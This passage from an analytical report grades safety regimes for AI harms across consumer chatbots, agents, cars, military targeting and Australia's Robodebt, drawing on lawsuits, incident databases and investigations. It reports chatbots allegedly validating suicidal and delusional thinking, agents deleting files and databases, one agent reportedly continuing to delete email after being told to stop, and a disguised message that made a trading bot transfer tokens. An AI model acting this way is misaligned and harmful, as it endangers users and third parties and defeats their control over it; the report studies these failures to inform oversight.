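and would be well worth the cost. If only one death in ten led to a payment, the saving would be $20 million, and a company that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out. Reputation matters to companies as well, but a family that never sees the conversations may not know it has a case.

Plaintiffs can sue mainly for negligence or under strict product liability. For negligence, they must show that the company owed somebody a duty of care and was careless. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But strict liability generally applies to products, not services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that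 the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this design choice is a defect.

Causation is harder to prove. Many things contribute to a suicide, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act rather than something the defendant caused. Companies may also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Calvert agrees, and thinks this argument would defeat most claims, including those for negligence. It is also unclear whether chatbot companies can use Section 230, a 1996 law that largely protects websites from liability for what other people post. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes a view that this defence is harder to use for generative AI, because it produces its own content.

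American courts have settled little of this. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused to dismiss a suit against Character Technologies and Google. She was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output is speech, and she let the product claims continue where they concerned the app's design. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, in California, allowed a federal suit against OpenAI to proceed alongside a similar one in state court, Courthouse News reported. On 3 December 2026 another federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported on 1 December that families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

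A revised EU directive treats software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Plaintiffs will still have to show a defect and a causal link, although the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases.

Lawsuits can also reveal some of what an accident investigation would, because a court can force a company to hand over conversations and internal documents. If a case ends in a confidential settlement, the family gets compensation, but other companies and the public learn much less than they would from a crash report.

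### Long emotional reliance

In most of the best-known cases, a chatbot allegedly became a person's main confidant over weeks or months and crowded out people who might have helped.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024 for wrongful death, product liability, negligence and unfair business practices (ABA Journal, *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*). Judge Conway refused to dismiss this suit after the companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. It was one of a group of cases that settled in January 2026. The terms are confidential, and a settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). The claim that the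 chatbot caused Setzer's death will therefore probably remain an allegation.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that it had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

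Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be true. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line and, a few messages later, agree that nobody else understands them. If OpenAI is right about the referrals, ChatGPT repeatedly used the main safeguard that SB 243 now requires without preventing the death. The referral count California will collect from 2027 is also a poor measure of protection, because a case like Raine's would add more than 100 referrals.

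In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four involved suicides and the others alleged psychological harm. According to McGuireWoods's (2025) summary of the complaint, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, which led to dependency and severe depression, and that it romanticised suicide during a roughly four-hour conversation before his death.

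A more recent suit tests OpenAI's argument about earlier risk factors. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They describe him as healthy, with no history of mental-health problems, and say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This would make it harder to blame an existing illness, but it is the plaintiff's account, and he could have had a problem that nobody knew about.

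### Reinforced delusion

A chatbot that tends to agree with people can also strengthen false beliefs. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's own estate brought the separate federal suit that Judge Seeborg allowed to continue. The defendants had asked him to dismiss or pause it because of the parallel state case, so he did not rule on what led to the killing.

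Adams's case matters for grading the defences because she was not the user. On-screen warnings, age checks and crisis referrals can protect only the person in the conversation, and the two companion laws cover suicide and self-harm rather than danger to others.

A father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. Two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis, from which both are recovering. Courts have not tested any of these claims. Severe delusions also occur without chatbots, so each plaintiff will have to show that the conversations made the delusions worse.

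### Medical advice

In October 2026 the parents of Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in California over her death earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has yet ruled on whether the advice caused her death. The alleged mechanism is simpler than in the suicide cases. An expert can compare the advice with normal medical practice, and medical records may show whether she followed it.

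A chatbot can also do harm by making a problem seem less urgent. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, which he survived. The AI Incident Database includes the case of a California teenager who reportedly died of an overdose in May 2025 after repeatedly asking ChatGPT for guidance on drug use.

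A company that sold a program specifically for adjusting epilepsy drugs at home would face the FDA's device rules, although the danger to the patient would be no greater than from a general chatbot used for the same purpose.

### Alleged help with violence

Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the claim. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

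That reply is harder to make about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over its contents but had not told the police. The shooter opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

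Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting accuse OpenAI of negligence. The American law firm Edelson filed seven of their suits in April (Edelson, 2026). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that witnesses announced 30 more in September, and that Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for them because it walked away from mediation. The provincial government has since sued as well. OpenAI wants the American court to dismiss the cases so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the cases involve the province's policing, mental-health care, firearms rules and schools.

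On 3 December, Judge Corley ordered that the conversations in evidence in these cases be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for keeping all of them sealed, partly under a federal law that protects electronic communications, but the judge found that OpenAI had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT.

Tumbler Ridge is unusual because one safeguard clearly caught the danger, eight months before the attack. The resulting ban failed because a second account was easy to open, and nobody outside the company knew there was anything to follow up. In a domain where near misses must be reported, the first ban might have triggered a report. But a duty to report users also has drawbacks. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger, so a low threshold would send the police to many homes where there is no danger. Since 1976, California therapists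 have worked under a compromise that requires them to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn in the Florida case, and the two companion laws do not create one.

### How many suits there are

ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation, counted 13 product-liability suits against chatbot companies in November 2025, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. By 1 December 2026, the San Francisco Focal put the number of suits against OpenAI that one San Francisco judge is coordinating at 33. Those over Tumbler Ridge are in federal court, and nine states have sued in their own courts, so the groups do not overlap:

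33 + 7 + 30 + 9 = 79

This is a minimum for OpenAI, since it leaves out the British Columbia government's suit, the Florida State University case and several others.

The total doesn't measure the number of harms, because nearly half of the suits come from a single shooting and the nine state suits are not about individual deaths. Calvert describes how law firms advertise for clients in this field, so a family with a possible claim is more likely to sue now than in 2024. The earliest deaths also occurred under weaker rules than today's. Setzer and Raine died before either companion law came into force, so their cases provide little evidence about how well those laws work.

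### Agents

With a chatbot, a wrong answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it. That person is a layer of defence, though a poor one if conversations with the chatbot have already distorted their beliefs. Giving an agent permission to act removes this layer. When a user gives an agent access to an email account and asks it to tidy the inbox, for example, the model chooses an action, such as deleting a message, and software carries it out at once. The model then reads the result and chooses the next action. One request can lead to hundreds of actions, and the user may see only the outcome.

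Companies and users can put defences back. An agent can ask for approval before risky actions, work on a copy of the data, or have access to only one folder. But people who approve 50 harmless actions in a row tend to stop reading the requests, which is another form of automation bias. Many users also turn approvals off because they want the agent to work alone.

Deleted data is the most common loss in the public record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a review of the AI Incident Database's new entries from February to April, lists several reported cases. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files. Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop. An agent from the coding company Cursor deleted a company's live database while working on a test version of the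 company's software. Anthropic's Claude Code deleted an education site's database and its backup snapshots. The last case is a common-cause failure, since the same permission gave the agent access to both the data and the backup.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It reportedly tried to delete her emails and carried on after she told it to stop. Yue said that she had told it to ask before acting, but that it lost this instruction when it condensed a long history to save space. Both safeguards were instructions to the model, so both failed when the model did not follow them. A separate control that cut off its access to the mailbox would have worked whatever the model did.

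Agents can also harm people who never chose to use one. The *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists an incident at the end of May in which Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts. Impostors have long tried to talk support staff into giving them access to other people's accounts. A bot that can grant access can be fooled in the same way, and by many impostors at once.

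A model also processes its owner's instructions and everybody else's text in the same way, so a stranger can hide a command in a web page, an email or a post. In May 2026, somebody reportedly sent a disguised message that caused a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw have stolen users' passwords. Companies train models to ignore hidden commands, but this doesn't always work. Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable.

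General laws apply here too. Hacking has been a federal crime since the 1980s, and every American state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that made or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system acted autonomously. In their October suits, the state attorneys general also raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. But no American safety regime requires a company to show that an agent will stop when its user tells it to.

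No death appears to have been publicly attributed to a consumer agent. None of the seven entries that Atherton grouped as agent failures from February to April involves a death, and the later cases described here involve money, accounts and email. Incident databases probably miss most small losses, because a person who can restore a deleted folder has little reason to report it, but a death would be much more likely to make the news.

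### The grades

The table covers the United States unless it mentions the EU. The grades for agents apply to products that the public can use without a professional, such as an assistant with access to email or files.

| Question | Consumer chatbots | Consumer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before use? | None for the product. The EU requires risk assessments for the most powerful models. | The same, and nothing specific to the power to act. |
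| Explicit failure target? | None. | None. |
| Independent review? | Weak. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test a model before release. | Weak. Outside researchers often find flaws, but usually after release. |
| Mandatory reporting? | Weak. The EU requires reports of serious incidents with the most powerful models. California will collect referral counts from 2027, but these are not reports of harm. | Weak. Companies must disclose some data leaks, but not deleted files or actions that a user did not want. |
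| Independent investigation? | Weak. Police and courts examine some cases, but no agency does so routinely. | Weak. The company or the user usually works out what happened. |
| Power to stop use? | Mixed. American authorities usually have to go to court. Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023. | Mixed for a company's own service. Weak for open-source agents, since nobody can recall copies on users' computers. |

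Neither chatbots nor agents have defences that meet the definition of a mature safety regime. Both fall well below authorised medical devices, mainly because device makers have to report injuries and the FDA can order a recall. Chatbots now have somewhat better defences than agents, thanks to the companion laws. The alleged deaths so far all involve chatbots, although agents should have produced deaths first if the weakest regime determined where serious harm came first. Agents have probably not done so because they reached the public later and people have mostly given them access to files and money, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

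## Grading the domains in between: cars, warfare and public benefits

Cars, warfare and public benefits fall between aviation and consumer chatbots in the strength of their defences. Car makers have to meet official standards, though in the United States no regulator checks a new model before it goes on sale. Armed forces review their own weapons. Benefit agencies answer to courts and tribunals, usually after the damage is done. If harm rises steadily as defences weaken, these domains should have worse records than aviation and better ones than consumer chatbots.

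### Who checks a car

American car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the standards for things like brakes, airbags and lights set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA buys some cars afterwards to test. No federal standard covers how well software must drive, but NHTSA can investigate driving software as a possible defect and order a recall.

In the European Union, an authority in one member state must approve a car model before anyone can sell it. Independent testers examine a sample, and this "type approval" is then valid in all member states. The rules cover some driving software. For example, a car with automated lane keeping must give its driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself. A maker can still cheat on the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed in Europe with software that recognised an emissions test,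 and American researchers and regulators exposed them in 2015.

American rules also treat driver assistance and driverless taxis very differently. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes on its own, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Companies sell it to consumers without a permit. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, and a company runs the whole fleet within a limited area. States decide whether to allow these fleets. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles, and companies need a second agency's permission to charge passengers.

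Driver assistance gets less review because the rules count the driver as a safeguard, much as the FDA counts the doctor who reads a program's recommendation. Drivers, like doctors, are prone to automation bias.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

Driverless cars did not always face much review either. Arizona had invited companies to test them on its roads and imposed few requirements. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

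The NTSB, which investigates selected road accidents as well as air crashes, reconstructed the collision from the car's logs. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the label changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

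The remaining safeguard was a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Like the designers of the Therac-25, Uber had removed independent safeguards before its software was good enough to do without them. Arizona's governor suspended the tests eight days after the crash.

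### Tesla and the attentive driver

The first known death in the United States with Autopilot in use occurred in Florida in 2016. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened a second investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers.

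NHTSA closed the second investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. It immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update were still crashing. In October 2024 it began a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system, and crashes in fog, dust and sun glare, one of which killed a pedestrian.

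The recall came more than seven years after the Florida death. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX less than five months after the first crash, and people criticised it for being slow. NHTSA had the power to act much earlier, but each crash had an obvious human cause, and investigators found a defect only when they looked at hundreds of crashes together.

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide the blame for one such crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and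 let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

The jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company's bill was

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal. Juries seldom quantify how much a machine contributed to a death, but this one assigned Tesla a third of the fault even though the driver was clearly negligent. The punitive damages also give the company a much stronger reason to pay for a fix than its third of the compensation would.

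### Crash reports and Waymo's record

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance or automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of impact. The window covers crashes in which the system switched itself off just before the collision. *Death by AI*, Tuovinen's survey of fatal incidents, mentions a suspicion that some cars do this to shift the blame to the driver. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies more time to report and dropping some of the less serious driver-assistance crashes. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla for filing many reports months late.

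Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check its crash counts against its federal reports. The choice of which human drivers and roads count as "comparable" is more open to dispute. The distance is also too short to conclude much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over that distance.

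On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Later that month Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix.

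The suspension shows that Waymo's cars can fail dangerously, but also that a regulator can act on a near miss. California was slower with Cruise, then owned by General Motors. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the business in 2024.

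Comparing Waymo's figures with Tesla's doesn't show that permits save lives, because the figures measure different things. Waymo's figures cover a machine driving alone, while the driver-assistance figures cover a machine and a person driving together, including the times when the person prevented a crash. Drivers have used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than the city streets where Waymo does most of its driving. Drivers can also switch Autopilot off when conditions get difficult, so its total may leave out the hardest miles.

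Most of the fatal vehicle incidents Tuovinen found in public databases involved Teslas, but there are millions of Teslas and only thousands of Waymos, and it was often unclear whether Autopilot was on. A fair comparison would need miles driven, broken down by road type, weather and driver, for both systems, and Tesla has not published this data.

### What review targeting software gets

Before using a new weapon, countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether it would break international law. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon requires a similar legal review. A Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

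Software that only recommends targets generally does not need that senior approval, because a person still orders the attack. The European Union's AI Act does not cover this software either, since it exempts military systems.

The main safeguard is the procedure for choosing targets. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes a six-phase American process that runs from setting the commander's aims to assessing the damage. In the second phase, officers must confirm that a proposed target is currently a lawful military objective, using several sources of intelligence rather than an old database entry. Military lawyers take part at each level of command. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds that American forces had in recent years used teams that advised on civilians near a target.

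One bad record can get past both the targeting officer and the lawyer, even though they count as separate safeguards, because the lawyer works from the same file and cannot tell that it is wrong.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had told parents it was closing because of the war, but the missiles struck within half an hour, while many children were still waiting. A teacher who survived said less than a minute passed between the two explosions, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths. Other accounts mention three missiles.

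A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to use. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the United States has still not formally accepted responsibility.

Published death tolls vary a good deal:

| Source | Deaths | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | Lowered from 168. Includes a six-month-old foetus. |
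| Airwars, October | At least 157 | All identified by name. 123 were children aged 13 or under. |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of them children. |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Given to the *New York Times*. |

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a still higher figure, 168 children and 14 teachers. This is probably a mistake, since the Associated Press report in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives 168 as the total for everyone, citing state media. Airwars' count is the most convincing because it is based on names and family relationships. All of these figures are above 100, so Minab passes that threshold whichever one is used.

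#### The old record

The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, its watchtowers were removed and separate entrances were opened, according to Just Security. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a 2018 satellite image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the target data, still listed the building as military, and officers at US Central Command used that listing to create the coordinates.

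The military had several chances to catch the error. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A former DIA analyst said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, and that staff had fallen far behind. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, take this as a sign that the military had come to treat stale data as normal. If the rule applied to this building, staff should have checked it at least once after its conversion, and probably twice.

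Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", The New Arab reported. Teams that work to reduce civilian harm might also have noticed that the intelligence was old. But their staff across the Defense Department had shrunk by about 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. None of them reviewed the site before the launch, according to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

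#### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). On one screen, users can ask for lists of targets, rank them by importance and choose which unit and weapon to use. Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024.

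Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with many other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many people worked on the targets at once, and some of the preparation had been done earlier, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace still reduced the time available for further checks.

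#### Did AI contribute?

In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and blamed "human error in wartime", as Klare recounts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed the early speculation about AI. But in September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven had contributed. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

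Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It later added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said they had already found some. This suggests that software could have supplied the missing check, though it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts would also like an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps.

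These accounts are more compatible than they seem. People made the original mistake by failing to update the record, and Maven probably passed it on without adding another. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that this can still be a harm from AI, because software that turns old data into targets faster than people can verify them removes a defence. Lawfare (2026) disagrees, arguing that the problem is the Defense Department's own practices rather than the presence of AI.

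Under the but-for test, reliance on AI caused the strike only if the missiles would not have hit the school had officers built the list by hand. They might have hit it anyway. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But a slower process might have left the school off the first day's list or given somebody time to look at a recent image. The officials' account makes it more likely than not that reliance on AI played some part, but it does not show that the strike would not have happened without it. Logs of what Maven displayed and what its users clicked would be much better evidence than the word of anonymous officials.

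#### Who investigates

The Pentagon's investigation began in March, and officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. More than 120 House Democrats asked what role AI had played and got no public answer.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission based this on the US failure to update the data and confirm the target, which it said amounted to "more than mere negligence". In an earlier analysis, Just Security had called a war-crimes prosecution unlikely because the known facts pointed to a mistake rather than intent. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN's non-binding findings.

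The strike did not force the military to stop using Maven either. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme with its own funding.

Near misses reach the public mostly through journalists. Torpey notes that in September reporters revealed that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after an analyst's chatbot invented a claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. An airline would have had to report an equally serious incident.

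### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated calculation to claim back welfare payments. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took the tax office's figure for a person's yearly income, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the government wrote to ask them to explain the difference. People who did not reply, or could no longer find old payslips, could end up with a debt.

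The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Her average is

(13 × A$2,000 + 13 × A$0) ÷ 26 = A$1,000

The calculation therefore shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and the agency asks her to repay benefits she was entitled to. People on benefits are especially likely to have irregular work, so the error mainly affected the people the scheme covered.

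Before Robodebt, staff had investigated about 20,000 such differences a year. At its height, the scheme sent out about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the true figures themselves, which had previously been the agency's job.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In 2017 members of an administrative tribunal ruled against several of the debts. The government did not appeal or change the method, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, most other recipients never learned of them. The government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

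A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for money. As with the chatbot suicides, nobody can know whether the men would otherwise have lived. The financial harm is much better established, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

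Many people would reasonably not call Robodebt AI, because it applied a fixed rule that a clerk could work out on a calculator, and no part of it learned from data or inferred anything. It belongs in the comparison only if any automation counts. The Dutch benefits scandal is a closer match, because the tax authority selected families for checks using a risk model that had learned from past cases. Robodebt is still useful to a forecaster because its calculation was so simple that anyone could have found the fault. The agency could have prevented the harm without a better model, but it needed somebody with the power to stop the scheme when the lawyers and the tribunal objected.

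### The grades

The table grades the defences in the countries where the main cases occurred. The public benefits column covers the Robodebt years because the rules have changed since then.

| Question | Driver assistance (US) | Driverless taxis (California) | Targeting software (US) | Public benefits (Australia, 2015–19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before use? | Weak. The maker certifies its own car, and no standard covers how well it drives. | Mixed. Permits are necessary, but rest largely on the company's own evidence. | Weak. Testing is internal, and the senior review of autonomous weapons generally does not apply. | None. The scheme began despite legal doubts. |
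| Explicit failure target? | None. | None. | None in public. | None. |
| Independent review? | Weak. NHTSA usually looks after sale. | Mixed. Two state agencies decide. | Weak. Military lawyers may rely on the same faulty data. | Weak. The agency ignored tribunal rulings. |
| Mandatory reporting? | Mixed. Companies must report serious crashes, but some reports are late. | Strong. Companies must also report many minor crashes. | Mixed. Troops must report possible violations of the laws of war, but the public learns little. | None for wrong debts. |
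| Independent investigation? | Mixed. The NTSB examines selected crashes. | Mixed. The same. | Weak. The armed forces investigate themselves. | Strong, but years late. |
| Power to stop use? | Strong in law, slow in practice. | Strong. California has used it against Cruise and Waymo. | Weak. Only the government that uses the software can stop it. | Mixed. Courts could intervene once somebody sued. |

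Within the car industry, the record fits the claim. Driverless taxis face more review than driver assistance, and most known deaths involve driver assistance. But much of that gap is probably because far more cars on the road have driver assistance, and Uber's test car killed someone when driverless vehicles had very little oversight.

Cars do not fit the claim on the wider scale. They have clearly better safeguards than consumer chatbots, including a federal recall power, crash reports and an independent investigator. Yet machine learning in cars had contributed to deaths by 2016, years before the first alleged chatbot suicide. Two facts explain this order better than the rules do: a car can kill within a second of a mistake, and many people were using driver assistance long before modern chatbots existed.

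Warfare has about as few defences as consumer chatbots, and the deadliest single event in which AI reportedly played a part happened in war. This fits the idea that weak defences matter, but a missile is meant to kill, so a targeting error is far more dangerous than most errors in a conversation. A forecaster who ranked domains by their safety regimes alone could have put warfare near the top of the list, but would have left it out if they took "weakest defences" to mean consumer products.

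## Counting documented harms and adjusting for use

Cars have clearly better defences than consumer chatbots but a longer list of known deaths. How much this counts against the claim depends on how complete the lists are and how much people use each system. No official body keeps a worldwide count of AI harms, so a forecaster has to put one together from public databases, which editors and software compile mostly from news reports.

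### Building a count by domain

The choice of unit can decide the result of a count. Lawsuits are a poor unit because the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone led to 37 private suits, seven of them from one law firm, Edelson. By comparison, Psychiatric Times (2026) counted at least 10 suits for all chatbot cases up to the end of 2025.

Lawsuits also overlap. The eight that states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 share lawyers and long passages of text, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Events or deaths are better units to count, though counting deaths gives much more weight to domains where one failure can kill many people.

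The forecaster then has to remove duplicates and events in which nobody came to harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did this for three databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They treated an event and all the lawsuits and inquiries that followed it as one incident. Their largest source was the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories automatically and listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September. They kept 6,129 incidents from it after merging repeats and dropping reports with no actual harm or no contributing AI system.

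Sorting the remaining incidents by domain takes the most work, because the databases don't group them by safety regime. In his review of the AI Incident Database's new entries from May to July 2026, Atherton puts a stroke during an operation with the TruDi system in the same group as robotaxi crashes and delivery robots. He groups the Minab school strike with facial recognition and automated content moderation. These groupings suit a reader who wants an overview, but a forecaster has to re-sort the incidents.

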